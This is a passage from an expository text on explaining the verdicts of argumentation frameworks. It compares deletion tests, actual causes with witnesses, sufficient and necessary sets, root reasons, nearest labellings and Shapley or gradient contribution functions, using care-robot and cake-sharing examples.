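- Private: she asked for privacy, so do not alert the nurse. This attacks Alert.
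- New: this morning she signed a form that authorises alerts and replaces her old form. This attacks Private and Old.
- Old: her old form authorises alerts. This attacks Private.
- Expired: the old form has expired. This attacks Old.
- Renewed: the home renewed the old form before it expired. This attacks Expired.

Nothing attacks New or Renewed, so both are in. Renewed puts Expired out, and New puts Old and Private out, so Alert is in. The new form answers the privacy request, and the old form has no effect because the new one has replaced it. But if the program deletes New, Old is in and puts Private out instead. Alert is still in, so the but-for test does not count New as responsible.

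Deleting only New's attack on Private works better here, because it removes New's support for Alert without activating the backup, Old. New still keeps Old out, so no accepted argument attacks Private, and Alert is out.

### Actual causes and their witnesses

Liu and colleagues get the same result with a more general method. They turn the usual conditions for the three labels into one equation per argument and prove that the solutions are exactly the complete labellings. For the grounded semantics, the program takes the solution with the smallest set of accepted arguments.

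An intervention replaces an argument's equation with a fixed label and leaves the other equations unchanged. The program can intervene on several arguments at once, and the order doesn't matter. Fixing an argument as in or out has the same effect as Sakama's operations. To make an argument undecided, the program can delete every attack on it and then make it attack itself.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation for models made of equations, and Liu and colleagues adapt a later version of it. A set of arguments, with the labels they actually have, is an actual cause of the topic's label if it meets three conditions:

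1. Actuality: the arguments in the set and the topic all have the stated labels in the original labelling.
2. Counterfactual condition: changing the label of at least one argument in the set changes the topic's label, while the program holds some other arguments at their actual labels. These other arguments are the witnesses. There may be none, and the topic can't be one of them.
3. Minimality: no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

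To test New, the program makes it out and uses Old as a witness.

| Argument | Original label | New made out | New made out, Old held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | In | Out | Out |
| Renewed | In | In | In |
| Expired | Out | Out | Out |
| Old | Out | In | Out |
| Private | Out | Out | In |
| Alert | In | In | Out |

Holding Old at its actual label stops it from taking over, and Alert changes from in to out, so New is an actual cause. Renewed isn't, because New defeats Private whatever happens to Renewed. Choosing different witnesses doesn't change this, since a witness keeps its actual label and New's actual label is in.

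Every but-for cause is also an actual cause, because the set of witnesses the program holds can be empty. The definition therefore only adds to the causes that the but-for test finds.

Holding Old out may seem illegitimate, because the old form would have counted if the patient hadn't signed the new one. Liu and colleagues reply in effect that they use interventions only to trace dependence, not to claim what would really have happened. This is reasonable, but it means that different questions need different tests. Deletion can show a patient that the robot would have alerted the nurse even without the new form, but single deletions can't show an inspector that the alert relied on the new form rather than the old one.

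It's less clear that signing the new form caused the alert in the everyday sense, since it only replaced one valid authorisation with another. Liu and colleagues motivate their definition with a few small examples whose right answers they consider intuitive. They plan to develop general principles for such patterns of attack.

### Two arguments that are each enough

The example of overdetermination in Liu and colleagues has the same pattern of attacks as the care robot's framework, so the robot's alert should have causes of the same form. Checking the definition directly gives these results:

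- R alone fails. If R is out or undecided, F still puts P out and V stays in. The only available witnesses are F, held in, and P, held out, and either of these also keeps V in.
- F alone fails for the same reason, with R in place of F.
- R and F together pass. If both are out, P is in and V is out. Neither passes alone, so the pair is minimal.
- The rejection of P passes alone, because making P in puts V out.

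V also counts trivially as a cause of its own acceptance. The rejection of P is a cause too, but not a satisfying explanation, because it leaves open why the robot rejected P. Someone who wants the reasons in favour of the alert can limit the search to accepted arguments. Liu and colleagues prove that if an accepted topic has attackers but attacks nothing itself, at least one cause consists entirely of accepted arguments and includes an argument other than the topic. The but-for test doesn't guarantee this.

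The definition gives credit to R and F as a pair and doesn't divide it between them. It would count R alone as a cause if the program could hold F out while testing R, but a witness must keep its actual label, and F is actually in. Some people would prefer to call R and F each a cause, because if two people independently start fires and either fire would have destroyed a house, it would be odd to say that neither person caused the damage. Dividing the credit requires a graded measure, such as the Shapley value.

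A program can find R and F without witnesses, by deleting them together. However, deleting pairs gives the wrong answer about the two forms. If the program deletes both New and Renewed, Expired becomes in and Old becomes out. Nothing then counters the privacy request, so Alert is out. Deleting either form alone changes nothing, so this test treats New and Renewed like R and F, even though Renewed has no part in the actual defence of Alert. With witnesses, New passes on its own, and minimality then excludes the pair. The main advantage of the more complicated definition is that it distinguishes pre-emption from overdetermination.

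### Several solutions after one change

If the attacks form a cycle, the equations can have several solutions. Suppose the patient's request for privacy also withdraws the authorisation she gave in the form, and the form in turn is a reason to think that the request doesn't extend to alerts. P and F then attack each other. With R in, there is still only one solution: P is out, and F and V are in. But making R out leaves three:

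- F is in, P is out and V is in.
- P is in, and F and V are out.
- F, P and V are all undecided.

Liu and colleagues define a weak and a strong version of their counterfactual condition. The weak version requires the topic's label to change in at least one solution, so R counts as a cause of the alert. The strong version requires the label to change in every solution. R alone doesn't meet this requirement, but R and F together do, because setting both to out leaves only the solution in which P is in and V is out.

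Liu and colleagues use the weak version for their explanations and leave the strong one to future work. They acknowledge that the condition they adapted comes from models without cycles. The choice between the two versions doesn't arise here if the verdict came from the grounded semantics, because the grounded solution leaves F, P and V undecided. V's label has therefore changed, and R is a but-for cause.

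### Necessary and sufficient arguments

Another way to explain a verdict is to list the sets of arguments that could have supported it. Borg and Bex call an admissible set sufficient for accepting the topic if the set defends the topic and each of its members can affect the topic through a chain of attacks. An argument is necessary if it can affect the topic and no admissible set contains the topic without it. Borg and Bex prove that the necessary arguments are exactly those that belong to every sufficient set, when the topic is counted as part of each set.

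For the care robot, {R}, {F} and {R, F} are each sufficient to support V, and no argument except V is necessary. This is useful to the patient, who learns that either the danger or the form would have been enough.

New is necessary for Alert, even though deleting New doesn't change Alert's label. The two tests differ because the necessity test leaves the framework intact. A position can leave out New, but New still attacks Old and no argument in the framework can answer that attack, so no admissible set can rely on Old. The effect is much like holding Old out as a witness.

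Borg and Bex define necessity differently for rejected arguments. Argument A is necessary for the rejection of argument B if B is accepted once the program deletes A. This is the but-for test again, with the same weaknesses. New isn't necessary for the rejection of Private, because Old causes the rejection instead when the program deletes New. Yet New is necessary for the acceptance of Alert, which depends entirely on the rejection of Private. A program that used both definitions would have trouble explaining why New is necessary for the acceptance of Alert but not for the rejection of Private.

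Sufficient sets can also contain unnecessary arguments. {New, Renewed} is sufficient for Alert, although New is enough alone. Borg and Bex therefore recommend looking for minimal sets. In one of their examples, four accepted arguments defend the topic, but either of two separate pairs is enough, so a minimal sufficient set needs only two arguments besides the topic. In an example based on a system that the Netherlands Police use, they find that these methods reduce explanations to the core reasons. Shorter explanations are usually easier to follow, but a patient who sees only one minimal set may wrongly conclude that she could have prevented the alert by withdrawing the form.

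### Following the defence back to its roots

Another method starts from the accepted arguments and traces how they defend one another. Beishui Liao and Leendert van der Torre developed the version that Liu and colleagues use for comparison. An accepted argument directly defends another if it attacks one of the other's attackers. To find the topic's root reasons, the program follows these links back from the topic and collects the accepted arguments that have no attackers or that defend themselves, directly or through a chain.

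For Alert, the only root reason is New. Renewed would defend Old, but Old is out, so Renewed isn't part of any chain. For the care robot's alert, the root reasons are R and F.

The problem with root reasons is that the same set can describe different kinds of dependence. In the overdetermined case, the root reasons are R and F, and either one is enough to defend V. Suppose instead that two privacy arguments attack V, and that R defends V against only one of them and F against only the other. The root reasons are still R and F, but the alert now needs both, so deleting either one puts V out. Liu and colleagues' method distinguishes the cases by returning the pair as one cause in the first and R and F as two separate causes in the second. Their own objection is that root reasons can't distinguish between the two symmetrical defenders in the overdetermined case. That isn't quite right, because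 their method also returns the pair there.

### The nearest alternative labelling

The methods so far are meant to identify which arguments support a verdict. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, instead keep the framework fixed and look for the smallest change in labelling that would give a different verdict. They measure the distance between two labellings by counting the arguments whose labels differ. A counterfactual is the labelling nearest to the original, under the same semantics, in which the topic argument has a different label.

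In their example, a chef serves fish or meat with white or red wine, but never meat with white. This leaves three menus: fish with white, fish with red, and meat with red. If the chef suggests meat with red to a customer who doesn't eat meat, the nearest alternative is fish with red. It differs in two labels, because meat changes from "in" to "out" and fish from "out" to "in". Fish with white differs in all four.

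This relation doesn't always hold in reverse. Meat with red wine is the only menu that includes meat, so it is the nearest such menu to fish with white wine.

Alfano and colleagues also define a semifactual of a labelling as the furthest labelling from it in which the topic keeps its label. A semifactual can show that a decision holds despite disagreement about other matters. For example, the person who promised to help two friends at noon should fill her car's tank in two complete labellings, one in which she helps the first friend and one in which she helps the second. Each is a semifactual of the other with respect to filling the tank, so she has the same reason to stop for fuel whichever friend she decides to help.

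This method can't explain the care robot's alert. The framework has only one complete labelling, so no alternative labelling has V out. The grounded semantics always gives exactly one labelling, so it never provides a counterfactual. Liu and colleagues treat this as a serious failure, since an accepted argument should have identifiable causes. It is one if the aim is to find the responsible arguments, but for a real dilemma, it can be more useful to know which other coherent decision was available than which arguments supported the machine's decision.

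### What the methods find and what they cost

The table gives the results for accepted arguments other than the topic. The deletion row uses the grounded semantics, and the row for actual causes uses the weak version. The nearest-labelling method has no row because each of these frameworks has only one complete labelling.

| Method | Care robot | Care robot, if P also attacks F | New and old forms |
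| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting one argument at a time | None | R | None |
| Necessary arguments | None | None | New |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {R} or {F} | {R} or {F} | {New} |
| Root reasons | {R, F} | {R, F} | {New} |
| Actual causes | {R, F} | {R} | {New} |

Deletion and necessity give different results for R in the middle column because they treat self-defence differently. F can defend itself against P, so {F, V} is admissible and R isn't necessary for V. Under the grounded semantics, self-defence isn't enough for an argument to be accepted, so deleting R leaves V undecided.

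Liu and colleagues argue that their method is more selective than root reasons and sufficient sets. They prove that every actual cause made up of accepted arguments is contained in some sufficient set, but some sufficient sets contain no actual cause apart from the topic. In the middle column, for example, {F} is sufficient but isn't a cause. This selectivity is useful for finding what the verdict depended on, but less useful for finding whether the form alone would have justified the alert, because the method tests for necessity rather than sufficiency.

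Testing single deletions takes little computation under the grounded semantics. Each round of the computation adds at least one argument until it stops, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n rounds that add anything. The program repeats this computation once for each deletion. Testing every set of deletions takes much more computation, since 20 arguments have more than a million subsets.

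A naive search for actual causes takes even more work. For each argument, the program can assign either of two new labels, hold the label fixed as a witness, or let the argument's equation set it. With 20 arguments besides the topic, these four options give 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying small sets first would often avoid most of this work. Liu and colleagues leave both the complexity analysis and the algorithms to future work.

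Borg and Bex give an algorithm that finds the topic's defenders in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the framework's size. The necessary arguments are those that defend the topic in every extension containing it. But the algorithm needs the extensions as input, which can take a lot of computation under the preferred semantics, and it doesn't find every sufficient set. Alfano and colleagues show that problems about nearest and furthest labellings are generally harder than deciding whether an argument is in some extension or in every extension. They solve these problems by translating them for answer set programming solvers, which are general-purpose tools for difficult search problems.

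## Measuring how much each argument contributes

Deleting an argument and recomputing the labels shows whether a verdict depends on it, but not how much. If arguments have numerical strengths instead of labels, a program can measure how much each argument changes the result. It can also divide the credit for an outcome among the arguments that produced it.

### Graded frameworks

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) studies frameworks in which arguments can support as well as attack each other. Each argument x has an initial strength τ(x) between 0 and 1, which represents how credible or important it is on its own. A gradual semantics combines this initial strength with the final strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters to give its final strength, σ(x). The initial and final strengths resemble the default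 and final weights in a normative graph, except that neither can exceed 1.

Kampik and colleagues consider only graphs without cycles, so the program can compute the final strengths in a single pass. It starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose final strengths equal their initial strengths, and works towards the topic argument.

At each argument, the program first combines the attackers and supporters into a score s, which is positive if the supporters prevail. It then moves the argument's initial strength w some fraction of the way towards 1 if s is positive, or towards 0 if s is negative. The five semantics in the study differ in how they do this:

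| Semantics | Score s | Adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFQuAD | Product | Fraction \|s\| |
| SD-DFQuAD | Product | Fraction \|s\| / (1 + \|s\|) |
| Quadratic energy (QE) | Sum | Fraction s² / (1 + s²) |
| Euler-based (EB) | Sum | New strength 1 − (1 − w²) / (1 + w·eˢ) |
| Euler-based top (EBT) | Top | Same formula as EB |

"Sum" is the supporters' total strength minus the attackers' total. "Top" is the strongest supporter's strength minus the strongest attacker's. For "product", the program subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results. It does the same for the supporters, then subtracts the supporters' product from the attackers' product. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the product for that group is 1.

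One of their small graphs, with invented content, shows how DFQuAD calculates strength. The topic argument is that the care robot should alert the nurse. The patient's request for privacy attacks it, and her daughter supports the request by confirming that the patient meant it. All three arguments have an initial strength of 0.5. The confirmation stays at 0.5 and raises the request halfway from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.75. The request then lowers the topic argument 75% of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.125.

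### Four contribution functions

A contribution function assigns a number to the effect of an argument x on a topic a. Let σ₋ₓ(a) be the topic's final strength after the program deletes x. Kampik and colleagues compare four functions:

- Removal: σ(a) − σ₋ₓ(a).
- Intrinsic removal: σ′(a) − σ₋ₓ(a), where σ′ is the final strength after the program deletes every attack and support that targets x, but keeps x itself. This leaves out whatever other arguments do to x.
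- Shapley value: Σ [|X|! (n − |X| − 1)! / n!] × (σ₋X(a) − σ₋(X∪{x})(a)). The sum is over every set X of arguments that contains neither x nor a, and n is the number of arguments besides a.
- Gradient: ∂σ(a)/∂τ(x), the rate at which the topic's final strength changes as x's initial strength changes.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a coalition's winnings among its members. Here it is the average change that x makes when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the arguments one at a time. In the privacy example, the request lowers the topic's strength by 0.25 if it is added before the daughter's confirmation and by 0.375 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is −0.3125.

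| Function | Privacy request | Daughter's confirmation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The topic's strength actually fell by 0.375. Removal counts the confirmation's effect twice, once for the confirmation itself and once as part of the request it strengthens.

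### What each function guarantees

Kampik and colleagues test the functions against four principles, three of which also have a stricter, quantitative version:

- Contribution existence: if the topic's final strength differs from its initial strength, some other argument has a nonzero contribution. In the quantitative version, the contributions sum to the difference.
- Directionality: an argument contributes nothing if no chain of attacks and supports leads from it to the topic.
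- Local faithfulness: if a contribution is positive, slightly raising the argument's initial strength strengthens the topic, and if it is negative, this weakens the topic. In the quantitative version, the contribution also gives the approximate size of the effect per unit of change.
- Counterfactuality: the sign of a contribution matches the effect of deleting the argument, so a positive contribution means that the topic would be weaker without it. In the quantitative version, the contribution equals the size of that effect.

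| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution existence | QE and EB | QE and EB | All five | QE and EB |
| Quantitative contribution existence | None | None | All five | None |
| Directionality | All five | All five | All five | All five |
| Local faithfulness, both versions | None | None | None | All five |
| Counterfactuality, both versions | All five | None | None | None |

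The failures of contribution existence come from overdetermination. Suppose two attackers of strength 1 target a topic with an initial strength of 0.5. Under DFQuAD, either attacker alone reduces the topic to 0, so deleting one changes nothing and both have a removal contribution of 0. Their gradients are also 0. SD-DFQuAD and EBT have the same problem because one attacker at full strength already has the maximum effect. Shapley values avoid it by also counting cases where the other attacker is absent.

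Under QE, the same two attackers reduce the topic by 0.4. Removal gives each attacker −0.15, which leaves a quarter of the reduction unaccounted for. The Shapley value gives each −0.2, which accounts for all of it. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of arguments. If ten supporters of strength 1 raise a topic from 0.5 to 0.995, each has a Shapley value of about 0.05 but a removal contribution of only about 0.001. A reader who saw only the removal figures might conclude that the supporters had little effect.

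The published results for removal and intrinsic removal under QE can fail when some initial strengths are 0. Suppose x has a strength of 0.6 and y has a strength of 0.5. Three more arguments start at 0, each attacked by x and supported by y. These three arguments and x all attack the topic. Since x outweighs y, the three stay at 0 and the attackers' strengths total 0.6. Deleting x lets y raise each of the three to 0.2, so the total is still 0.6. Deleting any other argument also leaves the total at 0.6. Every removal and intrinsic removal contribution is therefore 0, although the attackers have weakened the topic. The results hold if all initial strengths are strictly between 0 and 1.

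No function can satisfy both local faithfulness and counterfactuality in every graph. Kampik and colleagues prove this with a graph that could represent the decision whether to alert a nurse on what may be a public holiday. If it is a holiday, nobody else will check on the patient, which supports alerting the nurse. But she will also be short of colleagues and busy with visitors, each of which attacks the case for alerting her. These three arguments start at 0 and get all their strength from the holiday argument. If the holiday argument has strength h and the topic argument, that the nurse should be alerted, starts at 0.5, the topic's final strength under DFQuAD is 0.5 × (1 − h(1 − h)).

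At h = 0.8, the topic's strength is 0.42. Deleting the holiday argument would raise it to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires a negative contribution. But increasing h from 0.8 would also raise the topic's strength, so local faithfulness rules out a negative contribution. The removal contribution is −0.08 and the gradient is +0.3. Both are correct, since the removal contribution concerns whether the holiday argument should be in the graph at all and the gradient concerns its exact strength.

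Kampik and colleagues also considered requiring an argument to contribute at least as much as any argument that can reach the topic only through it. They left this requirement out of their main list because it fails even in simple graphs. If a counterargument has made an attacker of the topic very weak, deleting the attacker barely changes the topic's strength, while deleting the counterargument restores the attacker and changes the topic's strength much more.

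Their practical example is a graph that explains a film's score of 0.85 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The acting and directing support the film, and the writing attacks it. All four functions give these signs, but they differ on how much the writing matters. It has the smallest removal contribution of any argument, −0.0042, but the steepest gradient, −0.21. The argument about the writing has an initial strength of only about 0.02, so deleting it makes little difference, but the score would fall quickly if reviewers criticised the writing more.

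### The cake example

We can also apply these functions to the choice between eating the cake and giving it to your niece. Giving it away scored 4 and eating it scored 2, so the topic is the margin of 2 in favour of giving. The contributions below are an original calculation, not a published result.

| Consideration | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Your niece is hungry | +3 | +3 | +3 |
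| Your niece would enjoy it | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Your mother releases you | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Your niece regrets the theft | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| You would enjoy it | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Your niece stole a toy | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| You promised to eat it | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The additive function behind these scores is not one of the five semantics, so Kampik and colleagues' results don't automatically apply. Some properties still hold because they follow from the definitions. Removal gives the exact effect of each deletion, and the Shapley values sum to the margin because the margin is 0 when there are no considerations.

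The removal figures sum to 6 because they include the release's effect in cancelling the promise, but not the effect the promise would have had without the release. The Shapley value splits this effect between the two arguments. In half of the possible orders, the promise is added before the release and lowers the margin by 2, which the release then restores. In the other half, the release is added first and neither changes the margin. The promise therefore gets −1 and the release gets +1. The theft and the regret work the same way, except that the regret only partly offsets the theft.

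Intrinsic removal also gives the right total here, but only because each reason has at most one modifier. If your father had also released you from the promise, deleting just one release would change nothing. Both releases would get 0, the promise would still get −2, and the total would be 0 instead of 2.

Comparing an argument's removal figure with the margin shows whether deleting that argument would change the verdict. Deleting your niece's hunger changes the margin to 2 − 3 = −1, so eating the cake becomes required. Deleting her enjoyment, the release or the regret produces a tie, which makes both options permissible. If any of the other three arguments is deleted, you are still required to give the cake away. The Shapley values would be misleading for this purpose. The release has a Shapley value of only 1, less than the margin of 2, but deleting it removes the requirement to give the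 cake away.

A designer can use the gradient to see which weights to estimate most carefully. Each extra unit of weight on your niece's hunger, her enjoyment or her regret raises the margin by 1, and each extra unit on your enjoyment or the theft lowers it by 1. The promise and the release have gradients of 0, because the release still cancels the promise completely if either weight changes slightly.

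### Dividing the credit for the care robot's alert

Shapley values can also divide the credit for a label, if the program scores acceptance as 1 and any other label as 0. In the care robot's framework, deleting any one of P (the privacy request), R (the danger to the patient's life) or F (the signed form) leaves V (report the missed dose) accepted, so the removal method gives all three a score of 0.

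P, R and F can be added to V in six orders. P causes V to be rejected only if it is added before both R and F, which happens in two of the six orders, so its value is −1/3. R restores V only in the order P, R, F, and F restores it only in the order P, F, R, so each gets 1/6. The three values sum to 0 because V is accepted both on its own and in the full framework. The values now distinguish R and F, which protect the alert, from P, which threatens it. They also divide the credit between R and F, which Liu and colleagues' definition of actual causes did not do.

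The Shapley value is less successful with pre-emption. For the example in which a new form replaces the patient's old one, the same calculation gives:

| Argument | Label | Shapley value for the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She asked for privacy | Out | −22/60 |
| New form | In | +13/60 |
| Old form | Out | +8/60 |
| The home renewed the old form | In | +3/60 |
| The old form has expired | Out | −2/60 |

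The new form gets the most credit, but the old form gets more than half as much, even though the robot rejected it. This happens because the average includes frameworks in which the patient never signed the new form. The values measure how useful each argument is across all these frameworks, so they can't show which form the robot relied on.

### Impact along chains of attack

*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) measures the impact of any set of arguments on a topic. Its frameworks have attacks but no supports or initial strengths, and the attacks may form cycles. It covers four semantics, including the h-categoriser, which gives each argument a degree of 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' degrees).

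The first measure revises an earlier one by Delobelle and Villata. It deletes every attack from outside the set on the set's members, computes the topic's degree, and subtracts the degree the topic has when the whole set is absent. This applies intrinsic removal to sets. The earlier version deleted the outside attackers themselves, which also removed any other effect they had on the topic. It also gave the wrong result for an argument that attacks only itself. The self-attack lowers the argument's degree from 1 to 0.618, but the earlier measure put the argument's impact on itself at 0. The revised measure puts it at −0.382, the full loss.

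Their new measure uses Shapley values more locally, to divide each argument's loss in degree among the attacks on it. It then multiplies these shares along each path to the topic. A path with an even number of attacks counts as a defence and adds to the impact, while a path with an odd number subtracts from it. The impact of a set is the sum of its members' impacts.

In the care robot's framework, R and F have degrees of 1 under the h-categoriser, P has 1/3 and V has 3/4. Applying both measures gives:

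| Set | Revised deletion measure | Shapley-based measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {R} | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| {F} | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| {R, F} | +1/4 | +1/6 |
| {P} | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Deleting R alone now has an effect, because two attackers weaken the privacy request more than one does. But the h-categoriser doesn't solve overdetermination in general. Under the max-based semantics, which counts only the strongest attacker, F and R are equally strong, so the deletion measure again gives each 0. The Shapley-based measure still gives each 1/12.

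Al Anaissy and colleagues test both measures against nine principles. The measures differ mainly on balanced impact, which requires the impact of a set to equal the sum of the impacts of its parts. The Shapley-based measure satisfies this principle under all four semantics, and the deletion measure under none. Balance makes a set's impact easy to explain, but Al Anaissy and colleagues acknowledge that a balanced measure cannot represent arguments that are stronger together than separately. In the table, R and F jointly raise V by 1/4, but the Shapley-based measure gives them a combined impact of only 1/6.

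Under three of the semantics, the Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine principles and the deletion measure satisfies all but one. Under the fourth, which counts attackers and defenders, both measures violate two more principles, which limit the influence of unconnected parts of the framework. The cause is a fault in that semantics, which lets an argument's degree depend on arguments that have no path to it.

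Al Anaissy and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the Shapley-based measure's values always stay between −1 and 1. The values also don't have to add up to the topic's loss. For example, V falls from 1 to 3/4, but the impacts of P, R and F sum to −1/12. P's impact alone equals the whole loss, and R and F add positive impacts because they count as defences.

### Contributions of sets

*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends the four functions from single arguments to sets. The removal version deletes the whole set, and the intrinsic version first deletes the attacks and supports that enter the set from outside. The Shapley version treats the set as one player and every other argument as a separate player. The gradient version takes the largest gradient of any member, which helps someone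 find the most effective small change.

Sets of arguments are often more natural units than single arguments. In the cake example, deleting both the theft and the regret raises the margin from 2 to 3, so their joint contribution is −1, which means that a theft your niece regrets still counts against her. Adding their individual removal scores, −1 for the theft and +2 for the regret, would wrongly suggest that together they favour giving her the cake. Sets can also represent everything that one stakeholder has argued.

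Joint contributions can have the opposite sign from the separate ones. Naudot and colleagues give a graph in which, under QE, two arguments each weaken the topic but the pair strengthens it. To see how this can happen, suppose either of two painkillers alone would relieve a patient's pain, which is worth 2, but they interact, so taking both is worth only 1. If she has taken both, deleting either one raises the value from 1 to 2, so each contributes −1. Deleting both lowers it to 0, so the pair contributes +1.

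Naudot and colleagues define a principle called consistency that rules out such reversals. If two sets' contributions have the same sign, their union's contribution must have that sign too. Only the gradient version satisfies this principle. This is a weak reason to prefer that version, because the largest gradient in a union is always the larger of the two sets' largest gradients. The result therefore follows from taking a maximum and gives little information about how the arguments interact.

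With sets, the removal version now satisfies contribution existence under all five semantics, because deleting every argument except the topic always restores the topic's initial strength. However, none of the four functions gives the right total for every way of dividing the arguments into sets. Even the Shapley version fails, because it regroups the players each time it evaluates a different set. Naudot and colleagues also define a version that keeps one grouping fixed and treats each group as a player, and its values sum correctly.

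Grouping also makes Shapley values much faster to compute. Removal and intrinsic removal each require computing the topic's final strength twice, and the gradient version requires at most two computations for each member of the set. With k players, the Shapley value requires two computations for each of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players. If there are 20 arguments besides the topic, the value of one argument takes about a million computations. If 15 of them form one group, six players remain, and the group's value takes 64 computations.

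Al Anaissy and colleagues reduce the computation differently, by considering only subsets of each argument's direct attackers instead of subsets of all the arguments. If each of 20 arguments has at most three attackers, the program considers at most 8 subsets for each, or 160 altogether. This makes the measure practical for large frameworks in which each argument has few attackers, but it doesn't guarantee that the contributions add up to the correct total.

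### Explaining a change of verdict

People often ask for an explanation when a machine changes its mind. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, compare a graph before and after an update and explain why two topic arguments no longer rank in the same order. Instead of deleting arguments, they reverse changes. Reversing a change removes an argument that the update added, restores one that it removed, or resets an initial strength. They define three kinds of explanation for a changed ranking:

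- A set of changes is sufficient if the ranking still differs from the original after the program reverses every other change.
- A sufficient set is counterfactual if reversing that set alone, and keeping the other changes, restores the original ranking.
- A sufficient set is necessary if it overlaps every sufficient set and no smaller sufficient set does.

In their example, a trader must choose whether to buy or sell a commodity. A market condition, A, supports buying and attacks selling. For simplicity, an argument's final strength is its initial strength plus its supporters' final strengths minus its attackers'. The initial strengths are 1 for A, 1 for buying and 5 for selling. The update raises A's initial strength to 2 and adds two arguments, D and E. D, with initial strength 1, attacks A and supports E. E, with initial strength 3, attacks selling.

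| Changes in force | Buy | Sell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 4 |
| All | 2 | 0 |
| Only the rise in A | 3 | 3 |
| Only the addition of E | 2 | 1 |
| All except the rise in A | 1 | 1 |
| All except the addition of E | 2 | 4 |

The smallest sufficient sets are {A} and {E}, because selling no longer ranks first after either change alone. Only {E} is counterfactual, because removing E makes selling rank first again, but reversing the rise in A doesn't. Neither {A} nor {E} is necessary, but {A, E} is, because the ranking can't change without at least one of the two changes.

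These definitions treat a tie as a change in ranking. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón describe a sufficient set as one that produces the new ranking, but their formal definition requires only that the old ranking no longer hold. The rise in A meets that requirement, although it produces only a tie.

This difference matters for moral verdicts. Suppose your mother has not yet released you from your promise and your niece has not yet expressed any regret. Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2, so you are required to eat it. If your mother then releases you and your niece expresses regret, you are required to give it away. Either event alone would produce a tie, so the formal definition counts each as sufficient to explain the change, but neither alone would require you to give the cake away. Citing only the release would explain why you were allowed to give your niece the cake,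 but not why you were required to.

Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón prove that explanations exist exactly when an update changes the ranking. Finding the smallest explanations can take a lot of computation, because k changed arguments have 2ᵏ subsets to check. They provide a heuristic search and software to reduce this work. They haven't evaluated the method in real applications, which they consider too undeveloped for a useful test.

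## What an attribution shows about a moral verdict

The credit an argument receives measures its effect on a computation. Someone affected by the verdict usually wants to know which considerations made the action right, and the credit may not show this. A fact can change the verdict even if it doesn't count for or against any action, and the verdict may not depend on every consideration that matters morally.

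### What removal detects and what it misses

Different kinds of consideration can get the same credit, as in the case of the household assistant that keeps a smoker's secret. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues separate moral reasons from the facts that make them legitimate. The smoker's privacy reason is a premise that other arguments can challenge. The facts that the information is about the smoker and that someone else would receive it are axioms with no moral weight. They only ensure that the objection comes from the person whose privacy is at stake.

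If either kind of premise is deleted, the assistant tells the partner. Without the privacy reason, the partner's autonomy argument wins. The same happens without the fact that the information is about the smoker, because the program then can't build the privacy argument. Attribution by deletion therefore gives both premises full credit, although only the privacy reason is a reason for silence.

Removal also misses conditions that require something to be absent. The assistant keeps the secret partly because the smoker hasn't consented to disclosure. The knowledge base records the lack of consent, but no rule uses that record, since only actual consent triggers an exception. Deleting the record therefore doesn't change the verdict, although adding the smoker's consent would reverse it.

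Outweighed reasons are harder still. In the care robot case, deleting P (the privacy request) leaves the alert in place, just as deleting an irrelevant argument would. Ross thought someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction and make it up to the other person. Similarly, if the robot overrides the patient's request only because her life is in danger, it plausibly owes her an explanation afterwards. It owes her much less if she authorised the alert. P is out in both cases, so its label doesn't show which case applies.

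Numerical weights help with part of this. In the cake example, your own enjoyment has a removal score of −2 because it still counts against giving the cake away, while the promise scores 0 because your mother released you from it. But a nonzero score doesn't show that you owe anyone anything. You wrong nobody by giving up your own enjoyment, but you would owe an apology for breaking a promise still in force, even if your niece's hunger outweighed it.

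A program can detect these leftover duties by making them the topic. Suppose a further rule says that a robot that alerts a nurse against a patient's request ought to explain itself to the patient, unless she had authorised the alert. If R (the danger to her life) is present and F (the signed form) is absent, deleting the premise that she asked for privacy leaves the alert unchanged but removes the duty to explain. The request therefore gets no credit for the alert but full credit for the duty to explain.

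### Subtracting part of a reason

People often qualify a reason without discarding it, and deletion is too crude to represent this. *Subtracting Reasons in Normative Domains* (Faroldi, 2023) studies what happens when part of a reason's content disappears. In one example, a contract gives someone a reason to work from Monday to Friday, and their boss then gives them Tuesdays off. It is natural to think that the reason to work on Tuesdays is gone rather than outweighed by a new reason. The reason to work on the other days remains.

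Faroldi represents the content of a reason as a set of states, which one can think of as possible pieces of reality. In the simplest version of his theory, adding two reasons combines their sets, and subtracting one from another removes the states they share. A reason supports a conclusion if at least one of its states makes the conclusion true, or, on a stricter test, if all of them do. What remains after subtraction may not be a reason. For example, the fact that you made a promise is a reason to keep it, but little remains of that reason if someone else made the promise.

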